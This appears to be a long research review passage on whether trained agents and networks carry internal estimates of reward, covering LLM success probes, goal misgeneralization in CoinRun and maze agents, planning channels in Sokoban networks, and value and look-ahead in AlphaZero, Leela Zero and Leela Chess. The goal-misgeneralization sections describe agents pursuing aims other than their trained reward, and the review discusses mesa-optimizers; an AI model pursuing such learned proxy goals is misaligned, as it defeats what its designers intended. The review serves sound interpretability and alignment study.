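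A probe may detect only obvious features of the question, such as its length or topic. To test for this, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) sampled many answers to problems from American mathematics competitions and trained linear probes to predict each model's success rate from its activity just before it began to answer. It compared the probes with a linear model given only the words of the question. The scores are rank correlations between the predicted and actual success rates.

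| Model | Probe | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probe does better in every row, so something about the models' own chances is easier to read from their activity than from the wording. The correlations are moderate, and they fall as the model reasons for longer, possibly because the outcome then depends more on steps the model has not yet taken. The labels for GPT-OSS-20B were also noisy, with only five answers per question. Other probes beat simple baselines by less. Xu and colleagues report an average score of 0.67 for their probe and 0.62 for question length, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

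Studies of robots have to rule out different shortcuts, such as which task is under way and how much time has passed. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) examines vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. With the task and time step held fixed, every probe correctly ranked more promising situations above less promising ones at least 89.6% of the time. With shuffled data, none exceeded 51.2%. The paper suggests that the network may lose this signal where it compresses its activity toward an action, which would fit the assembly-line argument.

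### Did reinforcement learning put it there?

A model could have learned to estimate its success before reinforcement learning, since a model trained on large amounts of text has seen many hard and easy problems. The best evidence is in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) saved a copy of a small mathematics model at every step of GRPO training and fitted new probes to each copy. As the model improved, probes for how difficult people find a problem became more accurate, while probes for how difficult other language models find it became less accurate. Neither quantity is the model's own expected reward, so the study shows that training changes related information but doesn't establish what happens to the estimate itself.

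Choi and colleagues tracked the model's own expected reward during training with a probe that they kept refitting. Every 40 steps, they checked the probe against eight new answers per question. The probe's accuracy stayed about the same while the model became much better at the tasks, so reinforcement learning seems to have kept an existing signal up to date more than it created one. Xu and colleagues' results also fit this view. They compared two models trained from the same base model in separate reinforcement-learning runs and found that the neurons most useful for predicting reward overlapped far more than chance would explain.

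If that is right, a successful probe on a trained actor does not show that the actor inherited anything from its training objective. The probe may be detecting only general knowledge about which problems the model can solve.

### Does the estimate affect what the model does?

Xu and colleagues tried to answer this by removing the value signal from a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. One layer at a time, they set to zero the 1% of neurons that mattered most to their value probe. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. The damage was mostly to reasoning. For example, zeroing the neurons in one of those layers cut accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

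These neurons clearly matter, but perhaps not because they encode value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected neurons may overlap with unusually active ones, and disabling very active neurons can disrupt a network whatever they encode. In one layer, disabling neurons chosen by a standard pruning measure that ignores reward also cut accuracy to 48.2%. In another, disabling the value neurons left accuracy at 1.2%. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should choose worse between approaches but still solve easy problems, so a near-total collapse looks more like general damage.

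Lugoloobi and Russell shifted a model's activity toward "easy" along the direction that encodes how hard problems are for humans. The model's answers became shorter, more accurate and more likely to include program code, largely because it stopped repeating itself. The direction therefore influences behaviour, but a general shift toward "easy" doesn't test whether the model chooses an approach by comparing how likely different approaches are to succeed.

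A comparison between continuations comes closer. Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict how much each new paragraph had changed the chance of a correct answer, and used it in the four-candidate procedure described earlier. Keeping the paragraph that the probe rated highest gave an average accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. The model's activity therefore contained information about the paragraphs' relative quality that its ordinary sampling had not fully used. However, the probe reads that activity after the model has written the paragraph, so the information may not have been present beforehand.

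## What do trained actors aim at when their surroundings change?

We can test what an actor aims at by moving the thing that earned the reward and watching where the agent goes. This is more direct than looking for an estimate of reward inside the actor, because we can't predict from such an estimate what the actor will do in situations that training never covered. Agents trained by actor-critic methods suit this test well because they have no search to imitate, so any aim they have must come from the reward and the critic's estimates of it.

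### A coin in a new place

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran competently to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

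This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that died or got stuck would instead show a failure of capability. The programmers had specified the reward correctly, but in every training level, going to the coin and going right required the same actions and earned the same score, so the reward didn't favor either aim.

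Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a character that cannot see the coin would still bump into it. Their agents missed the coin less often than such a character would, which could reflect a weak attraction to coins or just skill at staying alive. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way did 3.63% better than its baseline, and suggests that avoiding monsters and lava might explain the whole difference.

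When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably in the test, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one.

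Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese placed somewhere in a square region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region from 1 to 16 cells across, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere. But the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, well after the corner had stopped being reliable.

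### Which of several possible aims an agent picks up

When several aims fit the training data equally well, the one an agent adopts depends on which is easiest to learn. In another maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a yellow diagonal line as the reward. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with the training data, because the reward had always been both yellow and a diagonal line. The preference for colour must therefore have come from the network and the way it learns.

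An agent can also learn one aim over another because it provides more frequent guidance. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. An agent that chose its actions to open as many chests as possible would have no reason to do this.

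### The critic and the actor disagreed

Langosco and colleagues also tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Some of that rise is reasonable, since a character near the end has few hazards left to survive. But a critic that had learned where the reward came from should have responded to the coin. The researchers also traced which parts of the image affected the estimate and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

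The actor and the critic had learned different things. In a version of the game with an end wall that the character could walk through, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. An actor that aimed for the highest estimate would have stopped at the peak or turned back. A plausible explanation is that training episodes ended when the character reached the coin, so training had included no situation in which it was better to stop moving right.

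So this actor inherited neither the true objective nor the critic's mistaken version of it, even though the actor and critic outputs shared most of their layers. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could learn the wrong aim even from a critic that had learned the true value function.

### Telling an aim from a habit

"Moves right" could describe an aim or a habit. To make the difference precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule d for reacting to what it sees:

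p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

η measures how plausible each reward function or rule seemed beforehand. By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second.

They tried this on a 20×20 grid, where each possible goal was a single square and each rule reacted only to the kind of square directly ahead. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

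| Path | As pursuit of a goal | As a fixed rule | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it always was | 5.7 | 20.8 | over 99% |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | over 99% |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99% |

The formulas sort these paths correctly, but the researchers built the paths to illustrate each case, and in a game as complex as CoinRun the sums are too large to compute. The definition also depends only on behaviour, so a network with no representation of any destination could satisfy it if its reactions were complicated enough. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so deciding whether such an agent has its own objective requires looking inside the network.

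### Cheese channels in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with the cheese always in the 5×5 region in the top right corner. They placed the cheese elsewhere and studied 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Two related networks, trained with the cheese in a region one or two cells across, did not pursue it outside the corner.

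A simple statistical model predicted 82.4% of the agent's choices from how far the cheese was from the corner, how many steps away it was, and how far away it was in a straight line. Straight-line distance should be irrelevant to an agent aiming to arrive quickly, because only the route through the maze affects how long it takes. Removing it from the model lowered accuracy only slightly, to 81.7%, but its contribution suggests that the agent responded partly to how close the cheese looked.

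Each layer of a network of this kind consists of channels, which are grids of numbers laid out roughly like the image. About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found that 11 of 128 channels had high values where the cheese was. To test what these channels did, the researchers replaced those values with ones recorded in other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

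Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, by setting a single value in one channel to 5.5, often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

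Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing one of the network's goals, which is fair if a goal is a place the agent navigates to. The agent found its way around the walls to the edited location, so it did more than turn toward a stimulus. But the channels encode where the cheese is, and nobody has shown that they also encode the value of reaching it. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded how the layer's activity changed when cheese was present. When they subtracted that change, the agent mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. When they instead added it to the activity the cheese already caused, the agent did not seek cheese more, although one might expect it to if the activity measured the cheese's value.

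The maze network passes part of the editing test from the first section, because changing an internal quantity changes the action in the predicted direction. But that quantity is the location of a cue, not an estimate of the outcome, so the result does not establish *value in use*. The evidence fits a learned attraction to cheese that competes with a learned attraction to the corner, and nothing found so far shows that the network compares the two on a common scale of expected reward.

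### Plans in a box-pushing game

Agents that play Sokoban come closer to choosing actions by their consequences. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In the version usually used for training, the player earns 10 points for finishing the level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

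The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. It learns by an actor-critic method and has no built-in search or model of the game's rules.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on this memory to make predictions about each square. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next be pushed off the square, if ever, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. These probes were very simple, with 160 parameters, but did far better than equally simple ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes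 from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

These routes affect what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result, then edited the agent's memory to mark the short way as unused and the first step of the long way as planned. When they edited the player's route, the agent took the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer edited. When they edited a box's route, it did so in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels.

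Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC on harder levels. Their probe could predict over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they edited the network's plan to add a new push, the edit often failed if the push would have led to an obvious dead end. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better plan and followed it. A cache of stored moves would probably not recover like this. But some edits may have failed simply because they changed one square at a time and left the old plan in place around it.

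### What extra thinking time does

A DRC can keep computing while the board stays the same. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, and the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely as the steps went on. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, six such steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. Of all these levels, the agent solved 6.9% that it had previously failed and failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. In many of the newly solved levels, the agent without the extra steps had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, blocking the rest of the level.

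The agent also gives itself extra time to plan. Near the start of a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Forcing it to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it often did that instead. Its plans also improved faster during the circles than at comparable moments.

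When its plan is incomplete, the agent paces, giving up a little reward now for a better chance of 10 points later. Training could have produced this as a habit, with no estimate of costs or benefits, even though it looks like a calculation about return. A probe for whether the agent was pacing did only a little better than always answering yes, so the network may not clearly represent whether it is pacing.

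Recurrence seems to matter here. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained an ordinary feed-forward network, and a probe on it predicted box pushes about as well as one on the recurrent network. The feed-forward network therefore also seems to form a long-term plan over successive layers. However, it has to start planning again on every move, and extra time does not help it.

### How plans grow, compete and disappear

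Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 hold the plan, and a researcher can read most of them without a probe. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. When the researchers wiped what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

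Plans begin as small patches of activity next to boxes and targets. Learned connections extend each patch one square at a time. The connections for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so a plan usually turns only when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same connections carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps so another route can replace it. In one large test level, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through it.

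When two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network also has separate channels for pushes further in the future, so it can plan to push one box right across a square now and another down across it later. The main features of this mechanism also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

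### What takes the place of the objective

Several parts of this process partly function as an objective. Targets attract plans, walls repel them, and the strength of a route determines whether the network follows it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare that strength to a Q-value, and say their network shows that mesa-optimizers capable of acting in an environment exist. In the slides for a talk on the same work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious and call the strength of a route "sort of a value function".

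Unlike a true Q-value, the strength of a route doesn't include the penalty for each step. To show this, the researchers built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They planted both routes in the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although the six extra pushes lost it at least 0.6 points. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one, so the choice depended on which route connected first and most strongly.

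Taufeeque and colleagues had been more sceptical in their 2024 paper. They looked for a value attached to each competing plan, didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by evaluating several plans and picking the best. A probe on the whole memory explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's estimate, but it was probably just counting the squares that the player was going to step on, a number that nearly determines the remaining reward. In that case, the critic's estimate is calculated from the plan and plays no part in choosing it.

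The two papers can largely be reconciled if route strength counts as a rough evaluation. Route strength reflects whether a route works and how firmly it is connected, and it determines which alternative is chosen. That is close to *value in use*, although it is simpler than the reward. The case is less clear under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective, because most of the preference for short routes is not represented anywhere as a quantity. It results from how fast plans grow.

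Some failures also suggest that the network doesn't add up the total reward of a plan. In one level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. The points for placing and removing boxes cancel out, so the loop only loses reward. Such cases are rare. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and that decision might still involve something closer to an overall evaluation.

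Unfamiliar surroundings can damage this network's skill without changing its aim. The researchers gave it a simpler output stage that works on boards of any size and tested it on long zigzag levels. It solved levels up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones because the plan faded before it reached the target. When they made the connections that maintain the plan 1.2 times stronger, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, kept their skill but used it to go to the wrong place.

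Both results depend on which goals led to different behavior in training. Target positions vary between Sokoban levels, so a network that headed for a fixed place would fail, and the DRC learned to plan toward the targets. In those levels, taking the shortest route is almost always the same as taking the first route that connects, because plans grow at a steady rate and the shortest usually connects first. The researchers had to plant half-finished plans in the network's memory to tell these two goals apart. In the maze network's training, going to the cheese differed only slightly from going to the corner, and the network learned some attraction to each. Planning lets the DRC reach its targets by routes it has never taken, but training never required it to represent the penalty for each step separately.

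## Do chess and Go networks carry an internal estimate of who is winning?

Networks with a value head almost certainly carry an internal estimate of who is winning, because they are trained to output one. It is less clear whether the policy head uses that estimate, or whether a network trained only on moves would develop one. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from probes, whose success is easy to over-interpret.

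### What a probe measures

A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as one side's lead in material, from a weighted sum of the numbers at some layer of a network. To train one, a researcher runs many positions through the network, records the layer's activity, and computes the quantity for each position. The researcher then fits the weights so that the sums come close to those quantities, leaving the network unchanged. The probe is kept simple because a more powerful one could compute the quantity from the placement of the pieces, whereas a weighted sum mostly detects what the network has already computed.

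A probe is usually scored on new positions by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. Suppose the true evaluations of four positions are 2, 0, −1 and −1, and the probe predicts 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The probe's total squared error is 0.5, and always guessing the average, 0, gives a total of 6, so r² is about 0.92. For yes-or-no concepts with equal numbers of each answer, a comparable score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

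As in the studies of actors, a high score means little without the same probe's scores on the raw input and on an untrained network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encrypted image contains as much information as the original but is far harder to use. Similarly, training can only make the information in the input easier to extract, which is why the score on the raw input matters. The untrained network matters because AlphaZero turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 at every layer, and even with random weights, some of these will happen to track the quantity of interest.

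These comparisons can show that training made a quantity readable, but not that later layers use it, because the probe would score the same if every later layer ignored it.

### The same knowledge behind good and bad moves

In Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves, probe accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of play. The network takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can make it predict weaker or stronger moves without changing its parameters. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. Average probe accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating, while the share of best moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest.

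Retraining only the last layer, which converts the network's activity into move probabilities, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activity from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in that band. The activity at low ratings therefore contained enough information to find the best move, although the original last layer didn't use it to select that move.

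Jiao and colleagues retrained a layer separately for each concept, and the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts. All 172 concepts describe the current board, and none predicts the result of the game. The experiment is more useful as a warning about interpreting probes than as evidence about value estimates.

### An engine's evaluation inside AlphaZero

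*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the published version of the 2021 work. The researchers probed a 20-block network for chess concepts throughout a million-step training run. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. They trained each probe on at most 100,000 positions from human games, which were not in AlphaZero's training data.

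Stockfish's total score was barely readable from the network early in training but became more readable after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, the r² after ten blocks exceeded 0.75, and it levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Many other concepts followed a similar course. They were hard to read from the raw board or the untrained network, became much more readable at around 32,000 steps, and were easier to read with each added block over roughly the first ten.

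AlphaZero thus developed something close to an engine's evaluation without training on one. But comparing probes of the network with probes of the raw board overstates the achievement. A material lead is an exact weighted sum of the input, yet the raw-board probes could not recover it because a penalty on large weights kept them from using hundreds of inputs at once. So some of the improvement over the raw board came from the network gathering scattered information into a few places, which is useful but simpler than judging a position.

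The probe's largest errors suggest that the network's internal estimate also includes at least one move of look-ahead. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search follows exchanges to their end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network's estimate has to account for the next capture. The next section covers experiments on look-ahead.

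McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts the value head responds to by predicting its output from them. The weights on the pieces settled near the values that chess books give, and material mattered earlier in training than king safety and mobility did. For the policy head, the evidence is mainly about timing. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, while many concepts were becoming readable, the policy's probability for the four standard replies to White's most common first move rose from 20% to 80%. The policy's use of the new evaluation could explain this timing, but so could the fact that both heads were learning from the same improving games.

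The policy's probabilities can be a poor guide to value even in a fully trained network. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. The policy from one training run gave them probabilities of 92.8% and 2.0%, while the policy from another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. This fits the earlier result that a search preserves whatever split the prior makes between equally good moves, and it is evidence against *value in the outputs*.

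In a well-trained AlphaZero, some quantities, such as threats and Stockfish's measure of material, are most readable in the early blocks and much less so near the end. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in a 270-million-parameter chess network, where accuracy on concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. The network may have used these quantities and discarded them, or it may store them in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. A low score in the last layers is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is absent.

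### Concepts taken from the search

Probes can detect only concepts that researchers have thought to test for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's search instead. For a given position, they recorded the network's activity at every step of the line of play the search rated highest and of some lines it rated lower. They then looked for a set of weights on that activity, most of them zero, that gave the top-rated line the higher score at every step. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.) These weights define a direction in the network's activity that separates the lines the search rates highest from those it rates lower.

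A direction that combines thousands of numbers to separate only a few lines may fit a single position and no others. To test for this, the researchers collected other positions in which the same direction separated good lines from worse ones. They took an earlier version of the network, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, and trained it on some of them to match the final policy head. Its performance on the rest improved faster than when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Only 2.4% of the candidate concepts passed this stage. Another filter removed 27.1% of those because they also seemed to appear in human games.

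Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new ones. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny and the players may just have learned to expect counterintuitive moves.

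The training of the earlier network matters more to the question of inheritance than the grandmasters' scores do. It shows that the network's activity contains some of the search's distinctions between good and bad plans, and that these carry over to new positions. A pure table of moves would contain no such distinctions. But each direction picks out a kind of plan, such as regrouping the pieces on the other side of the board, and the method doesn't require these directions to measure the chance of winning on a common scale.

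### What Leela Zero stores, and where

Leela Zero, an open-source replica of AlphaGo Zero, has two output heads simple enough that their weights show which inputs each one uses. Its largest network has 40 blocks, each with 256 channels laid out like the Go board. Many channels keep the same role across many blocks. Some hold the positions of the stones, and channel 166 resembles the final move probabilities from the first block onward. When the policy head is applied partway through the network, the eventual best moves stand out by about the tenth block, but the full set of probabilities isn't close to the final one until after the thirtieth.

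Passing is a legal move in Go but has no place on the board, so the network stores its rating for passing along the top edge. To make room, it stores one copy of the other move ratings a row below their true positions. The policy head's weights also let activity in the third row from the bottom leak slightly into the rating for passing. Rotated versions of a Go position are equivalent, but when four rotations of one position were compared, the version with its promising moves in that row had two to three times the pass probability of the others, as predicted from the leak.

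The value head combines the 256 channels into a single grid. It then uses the grid in a checkerboard pattern, where some points count in favour of the player to move and a second set, one column over, counts against. The policy head uses two other combinations of the same channels. The last shared layer can therefore hold information about who is winning that has little effect on the ratings of individual moves.

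The best evidence about what drives those ratings concerns ladders. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group of stones, the other extends the group to escape, and the first player threatens it again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the group is captured. If the defender already has a stone on that path, called a ladder breaker, the group usually escapes. Whether continuing the ladder is a good move therefore depends on a stone that may be far away.

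In 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether a breaker was present, Leela Zero gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. Copying the activity of channel 118 in the first five blocks from the run with the breaker into the run without it produced 79.9% of that change, measured in log-probability, which would lower the typical probability from about 40% to under 6%. The next most influential channel produced 15.7%. Information can travel only two points per convolutional block, so the network detects the breaker almost as early as it could.

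Channel 118 clearly influences the choice of move, but it does not measure who is winning. Its activity barely changes when moving one stone removes the ladder, so it seems to respond to a stone along a diagonal regardless of what that stone means for the game. Later blocks must combine this signal with signs that a ladder exists. The channel covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and other channels appear to cover the rest. This arrangement looks more like a set of learned rules than a calculation that follows the ladder to its end. The experiment measured only the policy head, so it doesn't show whether the value head's forecast also changed.

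### Networks that learned from moves

Probes can predict much the same Go terms from two networks that were trained differently. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared a network trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, a reinforcement-learning program similar to AlphaGo Zero. They gathered 9,524 games with written comments and trained probes on both networks to predict which Go terms the comment on a position would contain. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a position whose comment contains the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

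| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Point | A place on the board, or the score | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Across all the words tested, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. Go terms were much easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it. So a network can learn most of these concepts from moves alone, without search or reward.

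The correlation overstates how alike the networks are, because some terms are easier to predict from any network. For example, commentators mention openings when the board is nearly empty. The networks also received different inputs. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap for ko, since only ELF OpenGo was given earlier positions. Most importantly, no term in the table clearly refers to who is ahead. The closest is "point", which usually means something else and was predicted little better than by guessing.

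A small Go network trained in 2017 shows a more direct sign of a value estimate. It was trained only to predict human players' next moves and never received a result or a score. Pictures of its activity show a pattern that Go players readily recognise as a map of predicted territory, and the network averages this pattern over the whole board. Territory decides the game, so the average should roughly indicate who is winning. The network has no value head, so the map would be useful only for predicting moves.

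This is the best evidence here that *value inside* can arise from move prediction alone, though it comes from visual inspection rather than a scored probe. The map could also help predict moves without any judgement of who is ahead, because it shows which areas are settled, and strong players rarely play there.

### Testing whether the policy uses the estimate

In a network with separate policy and value heads, the most direct way to test whether the policy uses the value estimate would be to give each head its own copy of the last shared layer and erase the estimate from the policy head's copy only. If the moves stayed the same, the policy head would not be using the estimate at that point. The estimate might still have influenced the moves in earlier layers, so the erasure would have to be repeated there, using the value head's forecast to check that it had worked. If the policy does use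 the estimate, erasing it should change the moves most in positions where the right move depends on who is winning, such as a choice between a safe move and a gamble.

None of these chess and Go studies ran that test on a value estimate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues came closest in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the grandmaster study. They amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero at a layer before the policy and value heads split, and measured how the policy's moves changed. This tests whether the network uses a concept, but they applied it to strategic concepts, not to the network's estimate of who is winning.

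McGrath and colleagues raised a problem with editing in their 2021 preprint. Chess concepts depend on one another, so changing one can produce a combination that no real position has, and the later layers may then behave incoherently. A changed move would therefore not by itself show that the policy had been using the estimate. Edits of the same size in random directions would help to distinguish use of the estimate from incoherent behavior, as they did for the Sokoban agents.

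Studying only the policy head's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* analyses only the policy of a Leela chess network. But Miłosz and colleagues describe that network as trained on game results as well as visit shares, so game results also shaped the layers that feed into the policy head.

A better comparison would train two copies of a network on the same visit shares, one with a value head and one without, and probe both for an estimate of who is winning. An estimate in the copy without a value head could have come only from the search's choices. Silver and colleagues compared merged and separate policy and value networks, but did not examine what the policy network represented.

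## Does a chess network look ahead before it moves?

To choose moves for their consequences, a network needs some representation of what happens after a move, not just an estimate of who is winning now. Leela Chess Zero's network has such representations in at least some positions, and they affect which move it chooses. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence.

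### The network and the puzzles

They studied T82, one of the Leela networks in the earlier table of ratings. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or part of a word. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using only the numbers stored for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. T82 is a straightforward example of a distilled policy, because it learned from the records of searches that an earlier network had guided.

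Since a move's score comes from its two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on those moves' squares. To test this, they needed positions with a single, known continuation that was hard to find by rule of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and the best line for both sides. They count each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the starting player's second.

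They dropped any puzzle in which a tiny network of 390,000 parameters gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give every correct move at least 50%, and the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

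### Activation patching

Activation patching shows where a network keeps the information it needs for a decision. The researchers run the network once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. In the example, the change is on h6. They then run the puzzle again, but at one square in one layer they replace the network's numbers with those from the altered board and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. If the probability of the knight sacrifice drops sharply, the replaced numbers held something the choice depends on.

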